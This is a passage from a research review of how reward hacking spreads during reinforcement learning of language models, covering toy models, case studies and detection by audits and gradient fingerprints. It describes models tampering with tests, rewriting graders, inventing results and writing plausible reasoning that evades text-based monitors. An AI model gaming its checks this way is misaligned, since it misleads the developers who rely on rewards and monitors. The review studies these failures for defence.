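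How strongly an update pushes an answer's probability up or down depends on the pass rate V, the probability that the verifier accepts an answer. An accepted answer scores 1 − V above the average, and a rejected one scores V below it. Suppose 37 is equally likely on all 64 prompts, an update on one prompt carries over equally to the others, and the pass rate is 50%. If 16 prompts accept 37, the net push is 16 × 0.5 − 48 × 0.5 = −16, so 37 becomes less likely. If 48 accept it, the net push is +16. But once the pass rate reaches 90%, the net push with the same 48 prompts accepting 37 is 48 × 0.1 − 16 × 0.9 = −9.6. A wrong answer can therefore spread early in training and decline later.

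In this simple case, the wrong answer becomes more likely when the fraction of prompts accepting it exceeds the pass rate. In a real model, some prompts count more than others, so Li and colleagues weight each prompt by the model's probability of giving the wrong answer to it, multiplied by how strongly an update on that prompt affects the same answer on the prompt of interest. To leading order, the wrong answer then becomes more likely when the weighted share of prompts accepting it exceeds the current pass rate.

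The condition holds best when there are many prompts with similar pass rates, the weighted share is well away from the pass rate, and learning one correct answer has little effect on the others. It covers only the effect of a wrong answer on the same wrong answer to other prompts. The multiplication model breaks the assumption of similar pass rates, so the researchers checked the condition against the exact effect of other prompts. The condition gave the right direction for 93% of 28 averages over prompts and for 70% of 672 individual prompts. The effects it leaves out were about as large as the one it describes. Using the plain fraction of prompts instead of the weighted share lowered the figures to 71% and 53%, the latter close to chance.

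Learning one correct product did little to help the model learn the others. The average overlap between prompts' updates was 0.03 for correct answers and 0.29 for a wrong answer that all prompts shared, where 1 means that two updates point in the same direction and 0 means that they are unrelated. The same wrong answer can earn reward on every prompt, while most of the correct products differ. *SimHack* fits this kind of spread between prompts to data. The wrong answer has an advantage because it is shared rather than because it is wrong, so a reasoning habit that helps on many problems, such as backtracking in Countdown, could benefit in the same way. That possibility can't be tested with a multiplication table.

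Updates probably carry over between prompts in larger models too. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) found that the internal features of different samples had an average similarity of 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B, where 1 means the same direction. Feature similarity only partly determines how much updates overlap, so these figures can't be compared directly with the 0.03 and 0.29.

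### Less hacking or more

Li and colleagues ran 400 steps of reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, using ten random seeds for each version. When each wrong answer was rewarded on only one prompt, the hack fraction fell from 0.128 to an average of 0.025, and accuracy reached 97.4%. When the same wrong answer was rewarded on all 64 prompts, the hack fraction ended at 0.160 and accuracy at 84.0%.

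The ten runs averaged 0.160 but varied widely. Five ended between 0.02 and 0.08, four between 0.14 and 0.22, and one at 0.56. The median was 0.11, below the starting value, and the average without the highest run was also 0.11. Hacking ended higher when more prompts shared the wrong answer, but these runs do not show that training reliably raised it above its starting level.

To test whether shared weights were responsible, the researchers gave every prompt its own copy of the transformer and trained each copy on that prompt alone. Doubling the number of prompts for which a wrong answer earned reward then raised the final hack fraction by only 0.002, compared with 0.021 in the shared model. Because the copies had the same architecture and starting weights, this is strong evidence that sharing weights caused the dependence on universality.

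However, sharing does not explain most of the fall from 0.128 to 0.025. Even when the verifier accepted the same wrong answer on every prompt, the hack fraction fell by 0.090 with separate copies, probably because the correct answer started out more likely than the wrong one on most prompts. The effect of sharing is clearer in the odds of the wrong answer against the correct one. Compared with separate copies, sharing lowered the typical odds by a factor of about 2.7 when the verifier accepted the wrong answer on one prompt, and raised them by a factor of about 8 when it did so on all prompts.

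The learning rate determined whether hacking ended above or below its starting level. The table gives the average change in the hack fraction. "Exact" runs used the exact gradient with the Adam optimiser, and GRPO runs used eight sampled answers per prompt.

| Training | Learning rate | Wrong answer accepted on one prompt | Wrong answer accepted on all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.0003 | −0.103 | −0.051 |
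| Exact | 0.001 | −0.102 | +0.028 |
| Exact | 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 |
| Exact | 0.01 | +0.210 | +0.869 |
| GRPO | 0.0003 | −0.102 | −0.032 |
| GRPO | 0.001 | −0.098 | +0.623 |
| GRPO | 0.003 | −0.077 | +0.869 |

In every row, hacking ended higher when all prompts accepted the wrong answer. The main result of 0.160 depends on how the researchers chose the learning rate. They took the smallest one whose final verifier reward was within 0.001 of the best. Tripling that rate to 0.003 would have given a hack fraction of about 0.73, with the same verifier reward to three decimal places.

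In the growth laws, the learning rate only sets how much training a unit of time represents, but here it changed the outcome. Unfinished training doesn't explain the difference, because with the universal wrong answer, the verifier accepted at least 99.6% of answers by the end in every row. The laws describe very small steps, and larger ones can apparently change which accepted answer the model ends up giving.

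### Changing only the verifier

In the main experiment, the starting model changed along with the verifier, because supervised training taught each wrong answer on the prompts where the verifier would later accept it. In a control experiment, Li and colleagues kept the starting model fixed for each seed and changed only which prompts the verifier accepted a wrong answer on. The starting model gave that same wrong answer about equally often on every prompt.

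The shared model now suppressed the wrong answer more than a control with separate parameters did, even when half of the prompts accepted it. It clearly amplified the wrong answer only when all prompts accepted it and the learning rate was the higher one, 0.003. The hack fraction then rose by 0.439. This fits the condition, because with the wrong answer spread evenly, the weighted share was close to the plain fraction of prompts that accepted it, and the pass rate overtook every fraction below one as it approached 100%.

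How widely prompts shared the same verifier errors (universality) mattered more than the number of errors. When the researchers varied both eightfold, universality accounted for 43% of the variation in the final log-odds of wrong versus correct answers, and the error rate accounted for 12%.

A practical version of this comparison starts with two kinds of accepted error on every prompt, one shared by all prompts and one specific to each. Removing the shared error eliminates 64 accepted pairs of prompt and wrong answer, and so does removing all the specific ones, so the two fixes are equal by error count. At the standard learning rate, removing the shared error left the model with 98.7% accuracy, while removing the specific errors left it with 90.9%. At the higher rate, the gap was 38 percentage points (95% interval 22 to 55).

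Only the larger gap clearly depends on sharing parameters. The control with separate parameters also showed a gap of 6 points, so sharing accounts for about 2 points at the standard rate and 32 at the higher one. The verifier accepted at least 97.3% of answers under both fixes, so the reward reflected little of the difference in accuracy. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that a verifier's verdicts cannot in general reveal accepted errors.

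A KL penalty moved training back towards the filter, but this didn't always help. When each wrong answer worked on only one prompt, a penalty of β = 0.3 preserved errors that ordinary training would have removed. It kept the hack fraction at its starting level and lowered final accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

### Shared errors in language models

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained much larger models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract decimal numbers. They planted an error in the verifier so that, on every prompt, it also accepted any answer containing a chosen keyword. When the keyword was "Certainly", accuracy improved but stayed below the level reached with a correct verifier. When it was "python", accuracy fell almost to zero because the models learned to write code-like text and invent its output. Both keywords worked on every prompt,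 so an exploit's universality doesn't determine how much harm it does. A model can write "Certainly" and still solve the problem, whereas in the multiplication model, 37 always replaces the right answer.

An exploit also won't necessarily spread just because it works on every prompt. Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases. Phrases that were less common before training and tended to appear with wrong answers became rarer during training, even though the verifier accepted every answer containing them. Correct answers may have spread faster, as in the earlier example where a rare perfect strategy at first loses ground to a common good one. Li and colleagues' condition wouldn't account for this, because it assumes that reinforcing a correct answer to one prompt doesn't make correct answers to other prompts more likely.

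Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied errors specific to single problems. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on 250 small Python tasks, using either the original tests, about three per task, or about a hundred extra ones. The original tests accepted some faulty programs, which made up a steady share of the rollouts from the first steps of the 400-step runs. On new tasks, the model trained with these weaker tests scored only 0.2 points lower than the one trained with the extra tests. In two replications with other models, the share stayed flat in one and declined in the other. A filter would produce a flat share once the pass rate is stable, but Li and colleagues found a clear decline when each error worked on only one prompt.

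Li and colleagues suggest that universality could explain why studies disagree about whether reinforcement learning amplifies hacking. Faulty programs in Zhang's runs are specific to one task, while rewriting the check in Countdown-Code works on every puzzle. This is still a hypothesis because nobody has measured the weighted share in either study. Zhang's released rollouts would be a natural place to start measuring it.

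The idea also fits EleutherAI's results with Qwen3, where hacking rose sharply only when many problems allowed the model's favoured exploits. When few problems allow an exploit, each failure on the others lowers its probability. EleutherAI didn't measure how updates on one problem affected the others, so other explanations remain possible.

### Final shares, not sudden onsets

The multiplication experiment shows most directly that the same reward can strengthen or suppress a wrong answer, depending on where else the verifier accepts it. It provides much less evidence about sudden changes, because Li and colleagues mostly compare hack fractions at the end of training. They plot the full course of training only for the two extreme versions and don't measure when hacking begins. The model also didn't have to discover the wrong answers, because supervised training had already taught it to produce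 them.

Moya and colleagues derive a general condition for when accepted errors become a larger share of accepted answers under plain gradient ascent. One term measures whether the changes that make correct answers more likely also favour accepted errors, and it can be positive or negative. The other is never negative and grows with the errors' current share. While that share is tiny, its growth therefore depends mainly on what the model learns from correct answers, but once accepted errors are common, they can drive their own growth. The hack fraction could then stay low while accuracy improves and rise steeply later.

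The study is a workshop paper about a toy task. Its answers are two digits long, so a shared error is the same string on every prompt, whereas a language model's exploits may share a method but differ in every line. Still, the task is well suited to measuring onsets because it gives exact probabilities at every step, and the released code runs without a graphics processor. Researchers could give a correct answer and an accepted wrong answer the same low starting probability on the same prompt, then record when each passes 10%. With separate copies of the model, both answers should rise at about the same time. Any consistent gap in the shared model would show how much the spread of learning between prompts changes the timing.

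## What the cases share and where they differ

Wanted and unwanted behaviours can both spread suddenly, but the cases differ in how common the behaviour was at first, where its first rewards came from and how the researchers dated its rise. Countdown has two rows in the table below because one group studied search habits and another studied cheating. The row on test tampering describes Phi-4-mini, using the phases reported in *From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026). The row on proxy reward internalization comes from *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026), the June study of how models learn to judge their verifier. "None" in the onset column means the researchers described the change or pointed to a curve without giving a rate.

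| Case | Rate before training | Source of the first rewarded samples | Length of plateau | Definition of onset | Shape of rise | End state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Wait" in R1-Zero | Almost absent | Probably the base model's own answers | About 8,000 steps (4.1 million rollouts) | None | Occasional use, then spikes | Reflective words five to seven times as common |
| HAS puzzles | No success in 128 attempts | Warm-up with partial credit | About 450 steps after the warm-up (350,000 rollouts) | None | Abrupt | Nearly 100% solved |
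| Countdown, search habits (Qwen-2.5-3B) | Already common | Base model's own answers | About 30 steps (31,000 rollouts) | None | Abrupt in accuracy and length | About 60% accuracy |
| Countdown, cheating (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) | Almost never | Fine-tuning examples, 1.2% of them cheats | Under 100 steps (26,000 rollouts) | None | Abrupt | Over 96% cheating |
| Planted keyword (five rarer words) | 0.16% to 7.8% | Model's own stories | 11 to over 100 steps (1,400 to over 12,800 rollouts) | 50% of stories | Slow, then steep | Four of five words passed 50% |
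| Test tampering (Phi-4-mini) | Frequent attempts, mostly failing | Model's own answers | About 25 steps (6,400 rollouts) | None | Decline, then rebound | 99.9% tampering |
| Proxy reward internalization | Low | Model's own programs | About 164 steps | 25% in two evaluations running | Steep over the last 60 steps | About 65% hacks |
| Multiplication | 12.8% of accepted answers wrong | Supervised training | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | 2.5% to 16% of accepted answers wrong |

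Delays are better compared in rollouts than in steps, because one step contained 128 rollouts in the keyword runs and 1,024 in Gandhi and colleagues' Countdown runs. The word "wait" took hundreds of times as many rollouts to take off as most of the exploits did. But Qwen's search habits on Countdown took off after about as many rollouts as cheating did on the programming version of the puzzle, so a long delay is not typical of reasoning in general.

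### Where the first rewards come from

Some behaviours were common before training. Qwen-2.5-3B already checked its results and backtracked, and DeepSeek-V3-Base already reflected in some of its answers, although it hardly ever wrote "wait". Unwanted behaviours can also be common at the start. Phi-4-mini replaced the test function in many of its first answers, but few of those replacements worked.

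The keyword was rare but still appeared by chance, as did the exploit that Qwen3-4B used in 0.09% of its answers. Unless the true rates were much lower than the measured ones, most of the wait in both cases was spent making the behavior more frequent rather than finding it for the first time.

On the HAS puzzles, ordinary sampling earned no reward, and training made progress only after a warm-up with partial credit. *RL Grokking Recipe* also reports that a short warm-up made training faster and smoother on problems the model could occasionally solve. Partial credit might help models learn complicated exploits in the same way. Beigi and colleagues based the reward on the share of flawed tests a program passed, so a partly working exploit could earn some reward. Repeating their training with an all-or-nothing reward would show whether partial credit makes exploits appear earlier.

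Mixed training sets make rare solutions harder to find. Suppose HAS puzzles made up 5% of the prompts. With 768 rollouts per step and a success rate of 0.01%, a full solution would then turn up about every 260 steps instead of every 13. An exploit that works on all the prompts would still turn up as often as before. The disadvantage depends on how many of the prompts a behaviour works on, so a correct method that worked on all of them would avoid it too.

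### Growth that feeds on itself

Under the growth laws, reward makes a behaviour spread, and it spreads faster as more rollouts contain it. The experimental evidence that reward causes the spread is much stronger than the evidence that the spread accelerates.

The best evidence that reward drives the spread comes from studies of exploits. Removing confirmed exploits from the updates almost eliminated cheating in Wong and colleagues' runs. Beigi and colleagues copied a model that was hacking 40% of the time and continued training the copy with random rewards. Only 4% to 7% of its programs were then hack-like, so training without a meaningful reward did not sustain the behaviour.

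The keyword runs come closest to measuring the acceleration, because Prime Intellect tracked the keyword's share during training and compared several starting frequencies. The accurate predictions in *SimHack* are weaker evidence, because its equation also includes the spread of behaviours between prompts, so they don't isolate the self-reinforcing part.

For reasoning, the evidence for self-reinforcing growth is mostly the shape of the curve. On HAS, however, saving and reusing successful answers made the jump happen earlier, as we would expect if growth were self-reinforcing. R1-Zero's word counts are inconclusive because the output limit changed around when the spikes occurred, and the Countdown studies did not compare different starting rates.

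Wu and Tang placed a cap on correct rollouts, and tightening it made tampering replace honest solving sooner. This is some of the best evidence that correct solutions, too, depend on reinforcement.

### Settings that speed up exploits and solutions

Fine-tuning on examples sped up both reward hacking and reasoning gains on Countdown. More rollouts per problem can make hacking start earlier and should also help a model find a rare solution, but the HAS runs don't test this because they used 16 rollouts per puzzle.

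Starting with easier problems can also lead to both reasoning gains and reward hacking, as it did for solving HAS and for hacking in *SimHack*. REGEX probably helped with HAS by teaching a skill that HAS requires, whereas hard problems late in training probably made hacking more likely because the model gave few correct answers that could be reinforced instead. A developer who orders problems from easy to hard to improve reasoning could therefore make an exploit appear earlier in the same run.

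Exploits and solutions differ most in how they respond to difficulty. In the LeetCode experiments, harder problems made tampering spread faster and more reliably. On PREPEND, a harder puzzle family, even partial credit produced no full solutions. An attempt to solve a harder problem is less likely to pass, but a test function that can't fail usually works just as well. Reward can act on both behaviours in the same way and still produce opposite results, because difficulty changes how often each is rewarded.

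### Training as a choice between reasoning patterns

Chen, Li and Zou (2025), in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, describe RLVR as selecting among methods a model already has. (They are not the Chen, Zheng and colleagues who studied overtraining.) In their theory, a model first chooses a reasoning pattern, or general approach to the question, and then produces an answer. They assume each pattern has its own fixed success rate, so training changes only how often the model chooses each pattern.

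The researchers compared models before and after PPO on an easy form of Countdown, long arithmetic expressions, and hard problems in number theory and geometry. For every task except the arithmetic, they used the language model DeepSeek-V3 to sort answers into patterns. To measure a pattern's success rate, they gave a model the beginning of an answer that followed the pattern and let it finish. Training shifted the models towards patterns that succeeded more often. The success rates within patterns sometimes stayed nearly the same, most clearly on Countdown, but the theory requires them to always stay the same.

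Wu and Tang found something similar inside their models. They used pairs of sentences unrelated to programming to find a direction in the internal activations that represented taking a shortcut. The direction hardly changed during training, with a similarity of at least 0.99 on a scale where 1 means identical. Rollouts that tampered with the tests scored much higher along it than other rollouts. Training therefore seems to have made the models use an existing concept more often rather than build a new one. But the models may still have had to learn how to write a test function that can't fail, which takes more than a general concept of a shortcut.

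In the theory, the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β is the filter that Li and colleagues used as their null model, applied to patterns and their success rates instead of single answers and their rewards. For β = 0.001, which Chen, Li and Zou give as a typical value, if one pattern succeeds 10 percentage points more often than another, the ratio of its share to the other's grows by a factor of e^100. A pattern's initial rarity therefore has almost no effect on the ideal final result, provided its starting share is above zero, but it can still greatly affect how long training takes.

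In the analysis of plain gradient ascent without a penalty, progress is quick when the model's average accuracy already exceeds the success rate of every pattern except the best one. The best pattern's share then rises steadily, and the time it takes to come within ε of 100% grows at most in proportion to 1/ε.

A weaker model can go through a slow mixed stage first, which the researchers call entanglement. It occurs when a runner-up pattern also succeeds more often than the model's average. Reward strengthens both patterns, and the runner-up can gain more at first because the model uses it more. The theory's upper limit on the length of this stage depends on

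γ = (1 − share of the runner-up) / (share of the best pattern),

and can grow faster than exponentially with γ. In the paper's example, the best pattern starts at 5%, the runner-up at 70% and a third at 25%, so γ = 0.30/0.05 = 6. An upper limit guarantees only that the stage ends by a certain time, so the actual wait could be much shorter. In experiments on long arithmetic, models that started from different fine-tuning data either found the best pattern quickly or struggled before finding it.

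### If a hack is a pattern that nearly always succeeds

Chen and colleagues discuss only reasoning, but their equations don't depend on whether a rewarded answer is correct. We can therefore infer that their theory also applies to hacks, though their paper doesn't show this. A hack that always passes would be the best pattern wherever honest methods sometimes fail, and training should eventually settle on it. They also prove that, in their simplified model, fine-tuning makes a model use each pattern about as often as it appears in the examples. This would explain why fine-tuning data with only 1.2% cheating examples could give a model enough of a start on Countdown-Code.

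In the earlier example of a rare strategy whose share shrinks at first, 0.1% of rollouts always passed, 60% passed half the time and the rest failed. If the rare strategy is a hack, the model starts in the slow mixed stage, because the common honest method passes more often than the average of about 30%. Once the failing answers have almost disappeared, the average pass rate rises above 50%, and the hack can then grow steadily. This growth is quick only in the theory's sense, because a share near 0.1% still rises slowly under plain gradient ascent.

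If the inference is right, a hack should take off once the model stops finding better honest methods. In Beigi and colleagues' training, the pass rate on the stricter check peaked at 49% near step 100, and hacking reached 25% near step 164. Prime Intellect's keyword also spread faster when the visible score could not improve. However, hacking lowers the pass rate on the stricter check, so the peak near step 100 could be an early effect of hacking rather than a condition for it. Counting the honest methods in use at each step would help separate these explanations.

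The assumption of fixed success rates suits the keyword, which adds the same hidden reward every time. It does not hold for Wu and Tang's models, whose replacement test functions mostly failed at first and mostly passed later. It probably does not hold on HAS either, since the starting model's failed answer already proposed a suitable technique but implemented it badly. If researchers defended the theory by treating the failing and working versions as separate patterns, they would be defining patterns after seeing the results, and the theory could then fit almost any outcome.

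### One method for every prompt

One proposed difference is that a single exploit can work on every prompt, whereas each problem needs its own correct answer. The multiplication model supports this, because updates for a shared wrong answer overlapped much more than updates for different correct products. The whole training set reinforces an exploit that works on every prompt.

But general reasoning habits can also apply to every prompt. Checking a result and abandoning a failed approach are useful on nearly any Countdown puzzle. These habits differ from an exploit mainly in how much reward they add. If checking raises the pass rate from 30% to 40%, its advantage D is 0.1. Rewriting the grader so that every answer passes raises the rate from 30% to 100%, an advantage of 0.7. Under the plain-gradient law, this exploit spreads seven times as fast as checking from the same starting rate.

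The HAS puzzles are a stronger counterexample. One method, keeping track of how much of a sequence has matched, solves the whole family, and correct solutions spread about as abruptly as any exploit in the table. BouncingSim's problems also require closely related programs, and training on them produced a jump. Perhaps any rewarded method can spread abruptly when it suits most of the training set. Researchers could test this by training one model on HAS alone and another on HAS mixed with unrelated puzzles, with the same number of HAS rollouts per step. If the jump came later or more gradually in the mixed run, the share of the training set that a method suits would matter more than whether the method is an exploit.

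An exploit can spread widely even when its text differs from prompt to prompt. In *SimHack*'s second loophole, each cheating program had to list the expected outputs for its own problem, yet such programs came to dominate. Models can also switch between exploits. When Beigi and colleagues closed two of their three exploits, the remaining one reached 49% to 61% of programs within 60 steps, depending on which one they left open. A model's tendency to look for gaps in a verifier can therefore be as general as a habit of checking its work.

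### DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero on tool-use tasks

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* compares finished models on practical tasks with files, a command line and Python. Typical exploits include editing the script that measures performance and inventing results to skip a step. DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero have the same architecture and pretraining, but V3 exploited the tasks in 0.6% of episodes (95% interval 0.1% to 2.6%) and R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%). R1-Zero had the higher rate in all four families of tasks.

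This gap does not show that reinforcement learning caused the exploits. The benchmark doesn't specify which release of DeepSeek-V3 was tested, and describes the model's post-training only as focused on supervised fine-tuning. That fine-tuning could have taught V3 to carry out tasks as intended, while R1-Zero went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. If the V3 release had also gone through some reinforcement learning, the comparison would no longer be between a model with reinforcement learning and one without it. The benchmark describes the comparison as "observational". Testing DeepSeek-V3-Base would help, though a base model might struggle to use the tools.

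The paper's exploit rates for individual task families are also hard to interpret. It reports rates between 0.4% and 0.8% for V3, but it describes only ten instances per family with six steps each, so one exploit among those 60 results would already give a rate of 1.7%. The overall gap is large enough to remain despite some uncertainty in these figures. The appendix also describes the excerpts of model reasoning, including the plan to invent results from the class distribution, as synthetic reconstructions of recurring patterns.

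On harder versions of the tasks, V3's exploit rate rose to 3.9% and R1-Zero's to 22.3%, although neither model received further training. Hard problems may therefore encourage hacking during training in two ways, by making models attempt exploits more often and by leaving fewer honest successes to reinforce instead. The benchmark can't show how suddenly R1-Zero developed its tendency to hack, because it tests only the finished model.

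### How measurement can create a jump

As answers get longer, a word can seem to emerge even if the model uses it no more often per token. If "wait" occurs at random, on average 0.1 times per 1,000 tokens, about 7% of 700-token answers will contain it, compared with 63% of 10,000-token answers. A chart of the share of answers containing "wait" would therefore rise steeply as answers grew longer. Counting uses per token avoids this problem, but doesn't show whether the model is checking its work or just using an empty phrase.

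All-or-nothing scoring can turn steady progress into a jump, because small gains in the chance of passing each test can multiply, as small gains on each step of a long solution do. On HAS, the share of tests passed rose under partial credit while full solutions stayed extremely rare. A plot of the share of tests passed during the later 450-step plateau would show whether the programs were improving gradually. Even if they were, the abrupt rise in full solutions would still be real, because the reward at that stage depended on passing every test.

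Cut-offs in the definition of a hack can have a similar effect. Beigi and colleagues classed programs that did well on the flawed tests but scored between 0.1 and 0.8 on the stricter tests as "narrow-honest" rather than as hacks. These programs became more common before hacking took over. A program whose strict score drops from 0.15 to 0.05 changes category, although its quality has hardly changed. The overall pass rate on the stricter tests had been falling for about 60 steps when hacking met the researchers' definition of onset.

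Accuracy alone can also hide the change. Moya and colleagues show that errors can become a larger share of accepted answers while correctness still improves, if the verifier's acceptance rate rises fast enough.

The apparent onset of hacking also depends on what researchers count as tampering. *SimHack* labels a correct solution as a hack if the model's own test function is strictly weaker than the official tests. A model that adds a few ordinary tests below a correct program could meet this definition without trying to cheat. Such cases could raise the measured hacking rate before training and make hacking appear to start earlier.

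The threshold for onset determines whether and when a run counts as having changed. Beigi and colleagues' main model met their 25% rule near step 164 but was at 40% near step 180, so *SimHack*'s 50% rule would date the onset later. Llama 3 8B Instruct ended at 48%, which meets the 25% rule but not the 50% rule. Comparing exploits and reasoning gains fairly would require the same threshold for both, and evaluations frequent enough to show the slow growth before onset.

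## Telling a wanted sudden change from an unwanted one

When the reward in a training run suddenly climbs, developers have to decide whether to let the run continue. The reward curve can look the same whether the model has learned to solve HAS puzzles or to disable its tests. Moya and colleagues prove that no analysis of the run can be guaranteed to tell these cases apart if its only information about correctness comes from the verifier.

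### Swapping "correct" and "hack"

Moya and colleagues sort answers into correct ones, accepted errors (which they call hacks) and rejected ones, and assume that the verifier accepts every correct answer. If a model gives correct answers with probability p_G and hacks with probability p_H, the verifier accepts a fraction p = p_G + p_H of its answers. The *hacked share* is the part of these that is wrong:

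q = p_H / p.

Suppose the verifier accepts 60% of answers and 30% of those accepted are hacks, so 42% of all answers are correct. Now suppose acceptance, and therefore the reward, rises to 70%. If the hacked share of accepted answers rises to 35%, the share of all answers that are correct rises to 45.5%, even though hacks have spread. If the hacked share rises to 45% instead, the share that are correct falls to 38.5%.

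Under plain gradient ascent, the hacked share grows exactly when

(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0.

Here s_G is the gradient of the log-probability of a correct answer, the change in the weights that raises it fastest, and s_H and s_N are the corresponding gradients for hacks and rejected answers. The dot product measures how much learning from correct answers also makes hacks more likely, and the term with q is the effect of the reward that hacks earn.

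The simplest case has one prompt and one answer of each kind, each with its own logit. The log-odds of the hack against the correct answer change at the rate (1 − p)(p_H − p_G), so the more common of the two pulls further ahead, as Barzdukas and colleagues also proved. Swapping the names "correct" and "hack" leaves the formula unchanged because the verifier rewards both answers equally, so an accepted answer doesn't spread faster or slower just because it is wrong.

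### Why the training record can't settle it

The proof compares two imaginary training runs with the same starting model, prompts, verifier and random numbers. Every accepted answer is correct in one run, but some are hacks in the other. Both runs draw the same first prompt and sample the same answer, and the verifier gives the same verdict, so the weights change in the same way. Every later step is identical for the same reason.

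A detector that uses only the training record must flag both runs or neither, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate. This holds even if the record contains every answer, every gradient and the model's weights at each step. It also holds for any measure calculated from that record, such as the steepness of a jump or the variance of the reward.

Knowing that some accepted answers are wrong isn't enough to identify which ones. Any labelling of the accepted answers as correct or hacks has an opposite that swaps the two labels. A guess about a particular answer is right under only one of these labellings, and any change to training that makes hacks rarer under one makes correct answers rarer under the other. A penalty for moving away from the starting model has the same limitation because it uses no information about correctness.

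### How far the proof reaches

The theorem covers the worst case over every labelling compatible with the verifier. One such labelling marks a working sorting program as a hack and a program that shuts down the tests as correct. A programmer who reads the two programs can immediately rule out this labelling. Moya and colleagues acknowledge that knowledge of the task can exclude such labellings, in which case their argument no longer applies.

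The theorem therefore shows that a successful monitor needs knowledge about the task that the verifier doesn't supply, not that monitoring fails. When EleutherAI searched a model's reasoning for words such as "cheat", it relied on what people already know about cheating. This knowledge works well for catching a test function that always reports success, but it helps much less with a program that fails on one rare input or a long proof with a subtle gap. In those cases, everyday practice is closer to the worst case.

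The jump on HAS is a counterexample to the rule that hacks rise faster than correct solutions, so experience with earlier runs can't be used to reliably tell the two apart by speed.

### Auditing accepted answers

The most direct way to tell them apart is to check a random sample of accepted answers properly. If half of the accepted answers are hacks, five checks have only a 3% chance of finding none. If 5% are hacks, 59 checks are needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Random checks are therefore most informative after a behaviour has become common, which is also when a jump becomes visible.

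Moya and colleagues use audits to correct the training. They estimate from the audited answers which change in the weights would make hacks more likely, then move the weights the opposite way. This alone could also make correct answers rarer, because hacks and correct answers depend on the same weights. They therefore remove the part of the correction that would change the overall acceptance rate, so any probability the correction takes from hacks goes to correct answers.

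They tested the method on Qwen2-0.5B. The task was to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits from a lookup table. The verifier checked only the last pair. Every prompt contained a hint with at least one wrong pair but the right last pair, so copying the hint earned the reward. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and answers that the verifier would reject. Each run then had 20 rounds of GRPO with 16 answers per round, and the results table gives averages over five runs.

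| Training | Accepted | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| GRPO alone | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| Full correction, all accepted answers audited | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| Full correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 95.2% |
| Simpler correction, all accepted answers audited | 99.7% | 98.4% |
| Simpler correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 96.1% |

Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers took 72 checks per run on average, compared with 293 for auditing all of them. The simpler correction, which leaves acceptance unprotected, ended with slightly higher accuracy than the full method, but the full method was faster. When all accepted answers were audited, the full method reached 85.0% correctness after five rounds, compared with 65.6% for the simpler correction.

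These results show that a few correct labels can redirect training, but the conditions were favourable. The audits were always correct, and the model could already solve the task in almost a third of its attempts, so the correction only had to shift it between two strategies it already had. On a problem like HAS, where honest success is extremely rare at first, suppressing the hack might leave the model with no rewarded answers.

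### Accuracy on problems without the loophole

Accuracy on problems held out of training is another source of outside information. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems that included the correct answer disguised as a problem number. Training accuracy climbed steeply while accuracy on the held-out problems stagnated or fluctuated.

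The researchers identified hacks by replacing the hint with a wrong one. If the model still solved the problem, they counted its answer as genuine. The trained model scored 67.9% on test problems with the correct hint, but only 5.7% of its answers were genuine. After training on the same problems without hints, it reached 48.4%. On programming problems with a similar loophole, it scored 81.9% with the hint, 16.2% when only genuine answers counted, and 36.5% after training without hints.

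The held-out set for this test needs a checker without the flaw, because a model that has learned to rewrite its checker will also pass new problems graded by the same checker. A gap between training and held-out accuracy can also come from ordinary memorisation. The warning may come late. In simulations by Moya and colleagues where the hacked share started at 30%, correctness first rose and later fell, while the reward increased throughout.

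### Gradient fingerprints

The hacks that the hints caused were hard to see in the text because the model often wrote plausible reasoning that ended at the leaked answer. Wang and colleagues therefore looked at gradients. For each answer, they calculated how the weights of small add-on matrices in five layers would have to change to make that answer more likely. They compressed the result to 1,024 numbers and called these the answer's fingerprint.

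A clustering algorithm then sorts the fingerprints into two groups. A stronger language model, used in place of a human expert, classifies one group as the hacks based on 16 typical answers from each. Each remaining answer gets a score based on its distance from the centres of the two groups.

The method had an F1 score of about 80% on both programming problems and multiple-choice logic questions. F1 combines the share of hacks found with the share of alarms that are right. A language model that read only the reasoning scored about 10% on the programming problems and 40% on the logic questions. These comparisons are less impressive at late checkpoints. By step 30, 78% of answers in the logic runs were hacks. If hacks are the class that F1 measures, labelling every answer a hack would score 88% at that level. The early results on mathematics are more useful because the fingerprints already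 worked before hacking dominated, when the text-based monitor scored at most 43%.

Fingerprints are consistent with the theorem of Moya and colleagues. The gradients are part of the training record, so they can be used to separate two kinds of answer but not to tell which kind is wrong. That information comes from the judge's labels on the 32 answers it reads. If the judge swapped its labels, the groups would stay the same but every verdict would be reversed.

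The judge also approved answers too readily. At step 150 of the programming runs, it approved all the typical answers from the supposedly honest group, but only 55% of the group passed the test with a wrong hint. Some of this difference may arise because the typical answers don't represent the rest of their group. The method also got worse when more than 90% of answers were hacks, because the clustering algorithm tends to form groups of similar size.

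The fingerprints helped repair models stopped early in training. Wang and colleagues stopped the mathematics run at step 10, sampled new answers and kept those with the right result. They then used the fingerprints to remove suspected hacks and fine-tuned the model on the remaining answers. Genuine accuracy rose from 30.5% to 37.1%, compared with 32.0% when they chose the answers at random. On programming, it rose from 19.6% to 23.3%, whereas random selection lowered it to 15.9%. Both accuracies were still well below those reached by training without the loophole.

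### Can logs separate hacking from harmless change?

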